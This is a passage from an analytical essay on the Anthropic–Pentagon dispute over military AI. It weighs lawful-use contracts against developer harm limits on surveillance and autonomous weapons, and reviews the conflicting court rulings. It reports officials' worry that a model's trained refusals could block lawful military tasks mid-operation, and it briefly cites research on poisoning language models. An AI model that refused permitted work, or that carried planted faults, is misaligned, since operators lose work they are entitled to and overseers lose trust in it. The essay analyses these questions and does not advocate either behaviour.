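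The broad limit allows the search of location data that the narrow limit forbids, so it does not cover everything the narrow one does. A developer that objects to both helping with killing and mass surveillance has to ban each separately.

The narrow limit allows the target list and the boat strikes because a person gives the order in both. A ban on weapons that act without a person cannot prevent harm that a person authorises, however little thought they give it. Together, these two uses involve much of what critics of military AI most fear: killing at great speed, on evidence that few people have examined, and on legal grounds that outsiders cannot read.

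The broad limit is hardest to defend when the customer is under attack. Suppose an invading army is shelling a town from across a river and jamming the defenders' radios. The defenders want the target list to find the guns, the drone because jamming keeps cutting their radio links, and more shells to fire back. The broad limit forbids all three, although each might save people in the town. It would also forbid the invader from using them, but the invader may have another supplier.

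Under the lawful-use standard, the information missing for the target list and the drone is mostly facts about the battlefield, which a commander knows far better than a software company does. The boats and the location data raise unsettled legal questions, so people could agree on all the facts and still not know whether the use is permitted. So far, government lawyers have answered those questions in ways that let the government proceed.

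A developer could instead write limits that depend on public events. It could forbid searches of residents' purchased location data without a warrant. It could also forbid help with lethal strikes unless Congress had authorised the use of force. Congress has not authorised the boat strikes, although the Senate voted 51 to 48 in October 2025 against ending them. The limit on strikes would need an exception for self-defence, since a president may have to answer a sudden attack before Congress can vote. But the administration says the boat strikes are self-defence, so the exception would bring back the dispute the limit was meant to avoid.

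## The arguments for each standard

Each standard gives uncomfortable results in at least one of the six uses. The lawful-use standard let the boat strikes continue because government lawyers had approved them, and Anthropic's narrow limit lets an officer approve a target every 20 seconds. Defenders of both standards therefore argue more about who should set the limits, and why, than about individual uses.

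### Elected officials answer for war

In his post announcing Anthropic's designation, reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Hegseth accused the company of wanting "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, backed the government in court for much the same reason.

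1. Decisions about how to fight should rest with officials whom voters can hold responsible.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, called it "not democratic" for a company to add its own rules to the laws Congress had made, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*. Anthropic accepts the premise that operational decisions are the military's role and not a private company's, as Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

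This accountability can be weak in practice. When a Democratic senator asked Hegseth at a Senate hearing whether he could guarantee human involvement in every targeting decision made with AI, he instead talked about Amodei and Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to The Verge's *Pete Hegseth goes out of his way to call Anthropic CEO Dario*. But the senator can ask Hegseth again or vote against his budget, and she has no similar power over Amodei.

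2. A developer that forbids a lawful use takes part of such a decision away from those officials.

Hegseth told Amodei in February that no company could dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses, as Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported. Amodei answers that the two bans concern "high-level usage areas". Refusing to license a whole class of uses is different from vetoing a particular raid, but it still rules out every use in that class, including those the developer never imagined.

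A better reply is that the officials agreed to the bans. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, an Oxford University commentary, Rosen notes that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the contract in July 2025. An official who signs a contract containing limits is exercising his authority. This reply is weaker if the official had no other supplier to choose. Fortune (2026) reported Michael's account that the Pentagon was shocked by its reliance on Anthropic.

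3. So a developer should supply its model for every lawful use or stay out of military work.

AFPI accepts that a company may "decline its business", but Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that it cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This conclusion goes somewhat further than the premises support. If accountable officials should make these decisions, they may also decide to accept a supplier's limits, as they did in 2025. It follows only that officials must be free to refuse those limits, and Amodei concedes this.

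Michael's appeal to Congress also fits surveillance better than weapons, because the rules on autonomous weapons that he cites are the Pentagon's own and Congress did not vote on the phrase "any lawful use". Elected officials also disagree with one another. Senator Markey, in a letter published by his office (2026), called the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic "a chilling abuse of government power".

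### Commanders must know that a tool will work

Michael made this argument on a podcast. He said he wanted a steady partner, "someone who's not going to wig out in the middle", according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

1. A commander who relies on a model has to know before the fight that it will do its job.

The D.C. Circuit found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear a refusal during operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

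2. A harm limit leaves the commander unsure.

Michael tested Anthropic's ban with scenarios. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile. He considered an automatic response low-risk because the interception would happen in space, against "something that's trying to get you". In another, a laser shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception each time. He concluded that exceptions would never be enough because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years.

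Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so nobody had to predict further ahead than that. Michael could answer that weapons stay in service for decades, and that engineers cannot easily remove a model from a missile-defence system halfway through its life. That is a serious reason not to build such a system around a model with a disputed licence, but it has little bearing on software that an analyst could replace next year.

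A ban in a contract does not stop a model from running, and a trained refusal may remain after the parties delete the ban. Michael can therefore get the assurance he wants only by testing the model for refusals, whichever standard the contract contains. This objection is weaker against Thayer's version of the worry, because a vendor that can withhold or alter the next model creates some risk even if it means no harm.

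3. So the military needs models without harm limits.

Amodei starts from the same need but reaches the opposite conclusion, because a model that mistakes buses for troop carriers doesn't do its job either. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways", and defended Anthropic's wish to ask what the military was trying to do. An officer can tell at once that something has gone wrong when a model refuses a request, but she may not learn that it misidentified a bus until after the strike.

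### One legal standard is clearer than many private ones

Hegseth's order for standard contract language rests partly on this argument, as does the complaint about a "gray area" around Anthropic's terms.

1. The Pentagon buys models from many developers, and each writes its limits in its own words.

A headquarters might use one model to translate intercepted messages, another to match them with drone footage, and a third to draft a plan of attack. If each model came with its own list of forbidden uses, the staff would have to comply with all three. The strictest rule on any point would apply to any work that used that model, and a change to any list could force the staff to reorganise.

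Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls usage restrictions on technology "extremely common" and gives limits by country, industry and age as examples. The Pentagon buys a lot of software and can manage a few more restrictions. But it is much easier to check a customer's country or age than to determine whether a search counts as "mass" surveillance.

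2. The law is a single standard that the armed forces already know.

Lawyers can disagree about what the lawful use standard permits. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, ask what happens when legal interpretations diverge, and the boat strikes are a good example. The Pentagon can reply that its general counsel can settle a legal doubt for every unit at once, while nobody in the department can settle what eight companies meant by their own words. That is an administrative advantage, even if the counsel's answer is sometimes wrong.

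3. So the lawful-use standard is easier to follow.

These premises support having a single standard more than they support making lawful use that standard. If Congress or the Pentagon wrote one list of harm limits and put it into every contract, the staff would still have only one standard to learn. Some of those limits could also be clearer than the law. A lieutenant can more easily tell whether a person approved a target than whether ten civilian deaths would be excessive.

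### The law already balances necessity and humanity

Michael argues that existing rules are enough. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, he told reporters that there was "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that the Pentagon had long regulated autonomy. The fuller argument draws on the Pentagon's Law of War Manual.

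1. States weighed military needs against human suffering when they wrote the law of armed conflict.

States struck the balance in existing law with the weapons of their time in mind, and most now want to add to that law. In a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states called in October 2026 for negotiations on autonomous weapons. But they have not agreed on what a new treaty should contain, so a defender of the lawful-use standard can argue that existing law is still the only balance states have accepted.

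Dorsey and colleagues object that the United States has vocally opposed new rules while relying on the old ones. American officials therefore cannot cite the absence of a stricter rule as neutral evidence that none is needed, though their opposition does not make the old rules wrong.

2. A limit beyond the law upsets that balance, to the disadvantage of the side that accepts it.

The strongest argument for the lawful-use standard is that the law of armed conflict binds both sides in a war, while Anthropic's terms bind only its customers. Dorsey and colleagues acknowledge that military planners may see guardrails as constraints that "adversaries will not observe". If both armies had drones that could fight through jamming and only one had to ground them, that army's soldiers would be in greater danger.

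The point is much weaker against a ban on mass domestic surveillance. China gains no battlefield advantage when the Pentagon leaves ordinary Americans' travel records alone, although a few Chinese agents might escape notice.

3. So nobody should add a harm limit to what the law requires.

This argument confuses legal permission with approval. If one commander spares a workshop and another bombs it, both may have obeyed the law, and the law does not make the first commander's restraint a mistake. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of Catholic scholars who supported Anthropic in court, deny that every "legally permissible use of a tool is therefore appropriate", and most soldiers would agree with them on this point.

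### The developer knows where its product fails

Anthropic relied on this argument for its ban on fully autonomous weapons.

1. A developer has evidence about its model's failures that the customer lacks.

Some of that evidence is in the training data, which the customer normally never sees. Dorsey and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that found a small number of malicious samples can corrupt a language model of any size. An army that tested only the finished model might miss such a fault. Dorsey and colleagues also doubt that any fixed dataset can capture the changing conditions of a battlefield.

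The customer knows things the developer doesn't, including how the model performs on secret tasks and what else is available, and neither can judge a weapon properly alone. Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research.

2. The evidence shows that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

One reason to believe Amodei is that companies seldom point out their products' defects to a customer with $200 million to spend. This is not conclusive, because caution is also part of Anthropic's brand, and Chatham House noted that downloads of Claude rose after the refusal.

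Calling a model "too unreliable" also requires a standard of comparison. The theologians point to Waymo, which expects its self-driving cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. If trained soldiers mistake 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones, a model that only had to match them could also mistake 2 percent, while one held to Waymo's margin could mistake no more than 0.2 percent. Tests can measure a model's error rate but can't show which margin to demand. The developer's expertise doesn't extend to that choice, and the government can fairly claim it.

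3. So the developer should forbid the use.

A developer could issue a warning instead of banning a use, and Dorsey and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's position may amount to a product warning. The customer could then weigh the risk against the danger of doing nothing. But a warning protects only people who can act on it. Amodei refused to "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". The case for a ban over a warning depends on people such as a family in a car near the front, who cannot read the warning or decline the product.

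### The law lags behind what AI makes possible

Amodei made this argument about the surveillance of Americans. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups, supported him in a court brief on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

1. The laws on surveillance protect people partly because watching them used to take so much work.

2. AI removes most of that work, while the laws stay the same.

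Michael answers that the Pentagon has "always complied" with the law, but compliance offers little reassurance where the law does not cover the practice. He also complained that Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to "bulk-collect public information on people using their AI system", which suggests that the department thought such collection was lawful and wanted to keep the option.

3. Until legislators decide, a developer should keep its model out of the gap.

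A government lawyer could object that Congress has already had a chance to act. The House passed a bill on purchased data in 2024 but the Senate did not, and by leaving the practice alone, Congress has arguably allowed it. The natural reply is that a bill can also fail because the legislature runs out of time, so inaction is poor evidence of consent.

The two standards differ in how they treat a new practice by default. The lawful-use standard allows it until somebody bans it, while a harm limit blocks it until the developer is satisfied, perhaps because Congress has debated it. Waiting makes more sense where the harm is hard to undo. Once an agency has compiled a record of everyone's movements, it may keep that record for decades. If it has to postpone a search, it can usually run it later, although a spy may get away in the meantime. With weapons, waiting can lose a battle, so this argument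 supports Anthropic's other ban less strongly.

Rosen argues that gaps exist there too, and that updating a Pentagon directive takes too long to keep pace with the technology. A contract can change faster than a directive, whether for better or worse.

### A government that judges its own legality

Dorsey and colleagues are the main source of this argument.

1. A rule restrains a government only weakly if the government alone decides whether it has kept it.

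2. For secret military uses of AI, the executive branch usually makes that decision alone.

Courts and Congress sometimes intervene, but often years later. Dorsey and colleagues add that the administration may claim, as it did over Venezuela, that some decisions to use force belong to the president and are not subject to congressional oversight. If that claim succeeds, it will also remove one of the few outside checks.

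3. So a developer's limit adds a restraint that the law alone does not supply.

The Pentagon decides whether it has complied with the developer's limits as well as the law, and Anthropic could not see what its model was doing. A harm limit therefore seems to add a second rule without adding an independent judge. A defender can reply that some rules are harder to evade than others. Proportionality is an inexact standard, so an official can justify a strike with a favourable opinion. If the rule requires a person to approve each target and nobody did, an official claiming compliance would have to tell a lie that a log could expose.

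This reply works only for limits that depend on plain facts. "Fully autonomous" nearly qualifies if the parties define it, but an official could interpret "mass surveillance" as generously as he interprets "excessive".

### A supplier's responsibility for what it knowingly enables

Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. Philosophers discuss this kind of reason in terms of complicity, or responsibility for one's part in someone else's wrongdoing.

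1. Anyone who knowingly helps with a wrong shares some responsibility for it.

Under so broad a premise, even a power company that supplies electricity to a military base would be doing wrong. Most writers on the subject therefore treat complicity as a matter of degree. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that the degree depends on factors such as how bad the wrong is, how much the helper knew and how central the help was. Catholic moral theology has long distinguished formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, from material cooperation, in which the helper doesn't. It sometimes permits material cooperation for a good enough reason, especially when the help is only distantly connected to the wrong.

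Any cooperation by Anthropic would have been material, because the company did not share an aim of spying on Americans. But the help would not have been remote, because a model that combines millions of records carries out most of the surveillance itself.

2. Some lawful military uses of AI are wrong.

The theologians argue this directly, although they rely more on human dignity and the ethics of war than on the doctrine of cooperation. They hold that mass surveillance treats human relationships as mere sources of data. They also argue that it violates subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest and most local competent body should make a decision, because it gives a remote authority the power to judge people it does not know.

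On weapons, they hold that a just act of violence requires a human to judge whether the force is proportionate and spares noncombatants. They call such judgements prudential, "not mere pattern matching". They would therefore reject even perfectly reliable lethal autonomous weapons, which makes their position stricter than Amodei's.

Any ban in principle is hard to defend against Michael's example of a laser that burns up unmanned drones over an empty desert. He asked "who could oppose" it. The theologians' reasoning can probably accommodate the laser, because it raises hardly any concern about noncombatants. It is harder to reconcile with the statement they quote from the American bishops, which calls for human control over "any weapon system".

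Someone who shares none of these beliefs may ask why a company should act on them. The theologians also give secular reasons, such as that autonomous weapons obscure who is responsible for a death and make decisions too fast for a person to take part. These reasons are persuasive for a weapon that targets people, but much less so for one that shoots down missiles.

3. A developer that licenses such a use knows enough to share responsibility for it.

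Anthropic knew what was at stake because the Pentagon had asked it to remove two particular bans. Although it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, it would have known what kind of use it was permitting, even without knowing whether any officer had tried it.

Criminal law sometimes treats a supplier's knowledge of how a product is used as enough for guilt. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because he knew what the SS used it for. The court acquitted a technician at the firm who had no influence over the supply. Nothing in the Pentagon dispute compares with the mass murder in that case, and because the case involved a crime, it gives no legal support to a limit on lawful uses. But it shows why knowledge and control matter, and Amodei had control of the terms and a good deal of general knowledge about use.

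4. So the developer may refuse, and perhaps must.

If the premises hold, they justify more than Anthropic's two bans. A developer whose model helps rank human targets for an officer who barely looks at them is at least as closely involved in the killing as one whose model flies a drone. Anthropic could answer that, with the ranked targets, a person still makes the decision to kill. That matters for responsibility, but it matters less the more hurried the decision is.

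### Sellers may choose what they sell

1. A business may normally decide what to sell and on what terms.

Chatham House says that a buyer who dislikes a contract's usage restrictions can find another. A taxpayers' group similarly argued, in a court brief drafted by the law firm BCLP, that the government's treatment of Anthropic threatened the free market.

2. An AI model for the military is no exception.

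The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) sides with the government against Anthropic. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) says that control of operations "can't rest with a private permission structure" and that Anthropic wants to be seen as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it". *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November the institute also pointed the D.C. Circuit to Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI.

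A company that describes its product as uniquely powerful can't fairly call it ordinary too, but great power is at least as good a reason for careful terms as for having no terms. AFPI's position would also, oddly, leave a developer willing to support nearly everything the Pentagon does worse off than one that had never helped. O'Neill's institute would let the government treat a supplier's conditions as a security concern once the supplier is embedded, while Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to work with the military at all.

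3. So a developer may keep its harm limits.

This shows that a developer is entitled to set limits, but not whether those limits are good. The same freedom allows a developer to sell to the military for every lawful use, and allows the Pentagon to buy from another company.

### If another supplier steps in

Critics of harm limits reply to all of these arguments that the limits are pointless, because a less strict supplier will take the contract and the harm will happen anyway.

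The first step was largely correct in this case. OpenAI signed a contract for classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Three days earlier, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Anthropic had limited bargaining power because its peers had accepted the Pentagon's policy, and that the company risked losing influence over how the department adopted AI.

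But replacing Claude took time. According to a report in Low (2026), a Pentagon official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. Hegseth's order, quoted by Common Dreams, allowed up to six months for the transition. A delay prevents some harm if the forbidden use would otherwise have begun at once.

Whether a developer's refusal prevents any harm overall depends on the model that replaces its own. In an invented example, a military wants to make 1,000 autonomous attacks a year. With the first developer's model, 20 of them would hit civilian vehicles. The developer refuses, and a rival needs six months to install its own model. If the rival's model is equally accurate, the refusal prevents ten such hits in the first year and none afterwards. If the rival's model makes twice as many mistakes, it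 will hit 20 civilian vehicles in its first six months, so the refusal prevents no hits in the first year and leads to 20 more in each later year.

A developer that objects only to unreliability may do more good by supplying the better model with strict testing than by leaving the military to use a worse one. The comparison changes if its refusal leads the military to wait, or if rivals refuse too.

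Refusing a contract can also affect the terms a rival agrees to. OpenAI faced a public backlash for accepting the contract Anthropic had turned down, and Altman admitted the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", as Chatham House reports. He then obtained the March clause on surveillance, which probably forbids some lawful uses. Without Anthropic's refusal, he would have faced much less pressure to ask for it.

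A limit meant to avoid taking part in a wrong still serves its purpose even if someone else would do the work instead. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job developing them and points out that if he declines, it will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. If only outcomes matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked that George is responsible for his own actions in a way he isn't for the other man's.

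Christopher Kutz reached a related conclusion in *Complicity* (2000) by considering the firebombing of Dresden. Almost no bomber crew made a difference to the destruction on its own, yet it would be strange to say that none of them was responsible. Kutz argues that people are responsible for what they intentionally take part in, whether or not their share changed the result.

The replacement argument is therefore much stronger against Anthropic's weapons ban than against its surveillance ban, because the case for the weapons ban depends more on reliability. The argument is also awkward for Anthropic, which has long justified building powerful models partly by saying that others would build them anyway. The company should explain why it reasons differently about licensing them. The best explanation is probably that Anthropic builds models to have influence, and that this influence has little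 value if the company never uses it to refuse anything.

The argument that another supplier would replace Anthropic weakens officials' charge that Anthropic sought a veto. The ban takes decisions away from the Pentagon only if no other supplier can step in at once, and in that case it also prevents the use it forbids. Both arguments were partly true at different times. In February the Pentagon depended on Claude for classified work, and by May it had announced agreements with several other companies.

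### If the military already restricts itself

Armed forces often accept stricter limits than the law requires, in rules of engagement and in policies such as Directive 3000.09. Defenders of harm limits can cite this as proof that such limits are reasonable, while the Pentagon can reply that the military, as the customer, already sets them itself.

The practice refutes one claim made for the lawful-use standard, that the law already strikes the right balance and should be left alone. Michael himself doesn't treat legality as enough guidance. He said the military was developing risk-based procedures for different levels of autonomy, and he told DefenseScoop that "we want guardrails", as long as they suit lawful military uses. So the two sides agree that some lawful uses need further limits.

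Judging by military practice alone, the military customer is better placed than the developer to set almost any limit that depends on the circumstances of a battle. A commander who forbids strikes near a hospital knows where the hospital is, can lift the order if the enemy moves a rocket battery into the car park, and answers to a superior for the result. A software company lacks this knowledge, authority and accountability.

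The developer's case is stronger when the Pentagon drops its own restrictions, because the developer's limit may then preserve one that the Pentagon recently thought wise. If the developer had copied the approval process from the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 into its contract, Hegseth could not easily call the rule unworkable, because his department had written it and operated under it.

But he could say that circumstances had changed, and that changing the rule was his job. The military's restraint shows that a limit is workable, but not who should make the final decision when the military no longer wants it. To answer him, the developer needs another reason, such as its knowledge of the model's faults or its unwillingness to take part.

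A government that wants to bind itself for longer can pass a statute, which a secretary cannot repeal. It can also accept a supplier's limit, as the Pentagon did in 2025, but later governments may see that as their predecessor's agreement and try to get out of it.

### Neither a ministry nor a company

Several critics reject the choice between the two standards. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows.

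1. Many of the people whom military AI may harm are neither American voters nor customers of an American company.

Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, a practice that has long worried American allies. Dorsey and colleagues ask what voice civilians in and around the battlefield have in the dispute.

2. Neither the Pentagon nor a developer has to answer to those people.

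Critics use the argument from democratic accountability against both governments and companies. Elected officials answer for a war only to their own voters, and a family in Minab, Iran, cannot vote in US elections. Dorsey and colleagues say that private companies lack even that much accountability.

The critics also think Anthropic set its bar "problematically low". The company's two bans still allow mass surveillance abroad and AI that selects human targets, as long as an officer approves them. Amodei objected mainly that autonomous weapons are not yet reliable, so he did not rule them out once the technology improves. The critics think the dispute also made AI companies look like the only reasonable parties left.

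Much of this charge is fair. Amodei never presented the two bans as a complete ethics of war, and a developer that demanded everything Dorsey and colleagues want would probably have had no military contract. These points explain why the limits are lenient, but they don't show that the limits are adequate.

3. So states should set the limits together, in public and with binding force.

Chatham House compares AI with nuclear technology, aviation and research on pathogens, all of which have binding international rules, however imperfect. It says the most consequential decisions about AI are made "in contract negotiations" instead of in legislatures and international forums. Rosen says that OpenAI agreed its safeguards quickly, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight.

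The obvious objection to leaving limits to the law is that new law can take years to agree. A week before states met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The organisation complained that some states had used the convention's consensus rule to block progress for years.

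States have not agreed on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

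Dorsey and colleagues warned in February that if Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms, momentum towards a treaty could stall, because other companies would conclude that responsible design was bad for business. Anthropic did not accept them, so nobody can say whether the warning was right. Its main rivals did, and states still agreed to start drafting, which is mild evidence that the talks depend less on the companies than Dorsey and colleagues implied.

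Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover domestic surveillance. The third position also leaves open what a developer should sign while it waits. Dorsey and colleagues come closest to an answer. They want contracts that specify permitted and forbidden uses and how the parties will oversee them, thorough legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, and more openness inside the companies, including from their investors. Such a contract could contain harm limits, so people who want states to decide may still have to choose between the two standards for at least the next two years.

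## Whether a company's limit can hold against a government

While states negotiate, a developer that wants stricter limits than the law provides has to defend them against its own government. A government that dislikes a developer's terms can buy from another company, exclude the developer from other government business, or force it to supply the government. The United States took the first two steps against Anthropic and threatened the third.

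### Losing a customer and losing a market

The Pentagon needed no special power to stop buying Claude. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but she left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. Losing the Pentagon's business would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years from its own agreement, plus whatever it earned through contractors. A company with mostly civilian customers can survive that loss and keep its terms.

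Exclusion costs a company far more. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Before the injunction, more than 100 business customers asked about the risks of dealing with the company. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration.

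Much of this damage came from social media posts. After Trump's post, the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude. Hegseth's post barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, so a company that made boots for the Army could not have used Claude to answer customer emails.

The government later conceded that no statute authorised that ban, but Hegseth had not withdrawn it when Lin ruled in August. She pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to hire contractors who disobeyed. An order with no legal basis can therefore frighten a developer's customers for months.

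The government had a respectable reason to want more than an ordinary termination. Other companies build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon could not have removed the model just by ending its own purchases. Lin replied that Emil Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has suspended or debarred. Her second point is weaker, because Anthropic had been neither suspended nor debarred. But the Pentagon could have added a ban on Claude to the contracts where it mattered, without interfering with contractors' other work.

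The exclusion was never complete either. In April Anthropic announced a newer model, Mythos, and gave government partners access for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials on 17 April, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A developer whose product the government badly wants has more bargaining power than one that is easy to replace.

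### Forcing a supplier to deliver

Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act at his meeting with Amodei on 24 February, then used the supply-chain designations instead. The Act, passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders.

The rules for such orders would have given Anthropic some arguments. A company may normally reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that it had never sold Claude without the two bans. The government could have replied that the Commerce Department, which administers the rules, may direct a company to accept an order anyway.

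A successful order might have removed the bans from the contract in a day. Removing a trained refusal would have been much harder, because Anthropic would have had to train a new model. The company could have argued that the Act covers the sale of existing products but does not let officials dictate the design of new ones. It could also have argued that forcing it to change what Claude says violated its First Amendment right to free speech. Either argument might have failed, since the Act is broad and no court has settled how it applies to a model's training.

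In 1952 Harry Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. But Truman was not relying on a statute, and Hegseth could have cited one.

Three days after the meeting, Trump wrote that the government did not need Anthropic's technology, but he made a broader threat of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful while agencies stopped using it. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so nobody tested what those consequences would be.

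### Two designations, two statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 2 March, before the formal papers arrived, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation "political theater" and predicted that it would not survive a legal challenge. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The article's prediction has proved right under one statute but has so far been wrong under the other.

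| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, first enacted in the defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same list, but with data extraction added and "manipulate" instead of "subvert" |
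| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the measures | Prompt notice afterwards, with a chance to object, was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

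Michael had written that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic "an operational veto", and that this met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin disagreed because Congress had aimed the statute at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. Anthropic had stated its two bans openly and argued for them in emails to the Pentagon.

The statute also allows exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and it requires the secretary to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed an alternative. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had considered any.

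For its free speech claim, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without those statements, not just that it could have. It argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term would have led to the same measures. Lin answered that the bans had been in place for two years, and that no one called them a security risk until the dispute became public.

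She also concluded that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company, citing a filing in which the government worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because on 24 February Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted those terms. Government lawyers' fears months later are poor evidence of what he would have done if Amodei had agreed.

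Lin's ruling on notice rests partly on the D.C. Circuit's own decisions. In one, about Hesai, the court required the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. Lin saw no principled reason to give Anthropic less protection.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

In the D.C. Circuit's published opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote the dissent.

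The case depended on how the court read the word "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. Katsas accepted that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions", as quoted by the conservative news site RedState, but considered the motive irrelevant. He also called such manipulation a "certainty", since Anthropic openly says it trains Claude this way.

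The majority then asked whether the Pentagon had reason to worry, and found "ample support" for its decision. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the court used two pieces of evidence: Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Katsas concluded that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when the Pentagon expected it to.

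This evidence is weaker than the conclusion requires. The refusals described in Lin's order came from the commercial model at a public health agency, and Michael himself wrote that the contract clearly permitted the overseas use. Still, the majority was reviewing a prediction about security, and courts rarely second-guess such predictions.

Henderson thought Congress meant to stop subversive or deceptive interference with government technology, such as sabotage by a foreign adversary. In her view, a company that openly builds known restrictions into its own product is neither subversive nor deceptive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this must be an error, as MeriTalk and RedState report the opposite.

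The statute's wording gives each side some support. Henderson's reading requires bad intent, which "sabotage" and "maliciously" both imply, and a general word at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the words before it. But "extract data" does not clearly imply bad intent, and in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary".

The strongest reason to doubt the majority's reading is its breadth. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, which counts as manipulation in Katsas's sense. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But if courts defer to those findings, suppliers will depend mainly on his restraint. Henderson warned that a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

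Other suppliers share her concern. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen briefs for Anthropic, including one from Industry Trade Associations (2026) and one from employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists one for the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. The number of briefs does not show who is right about the law. But the trade associations represent companies that sell to the government and would be exposed to the same power. One of the associations, CCIA, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had increased contractors' uncertainty.

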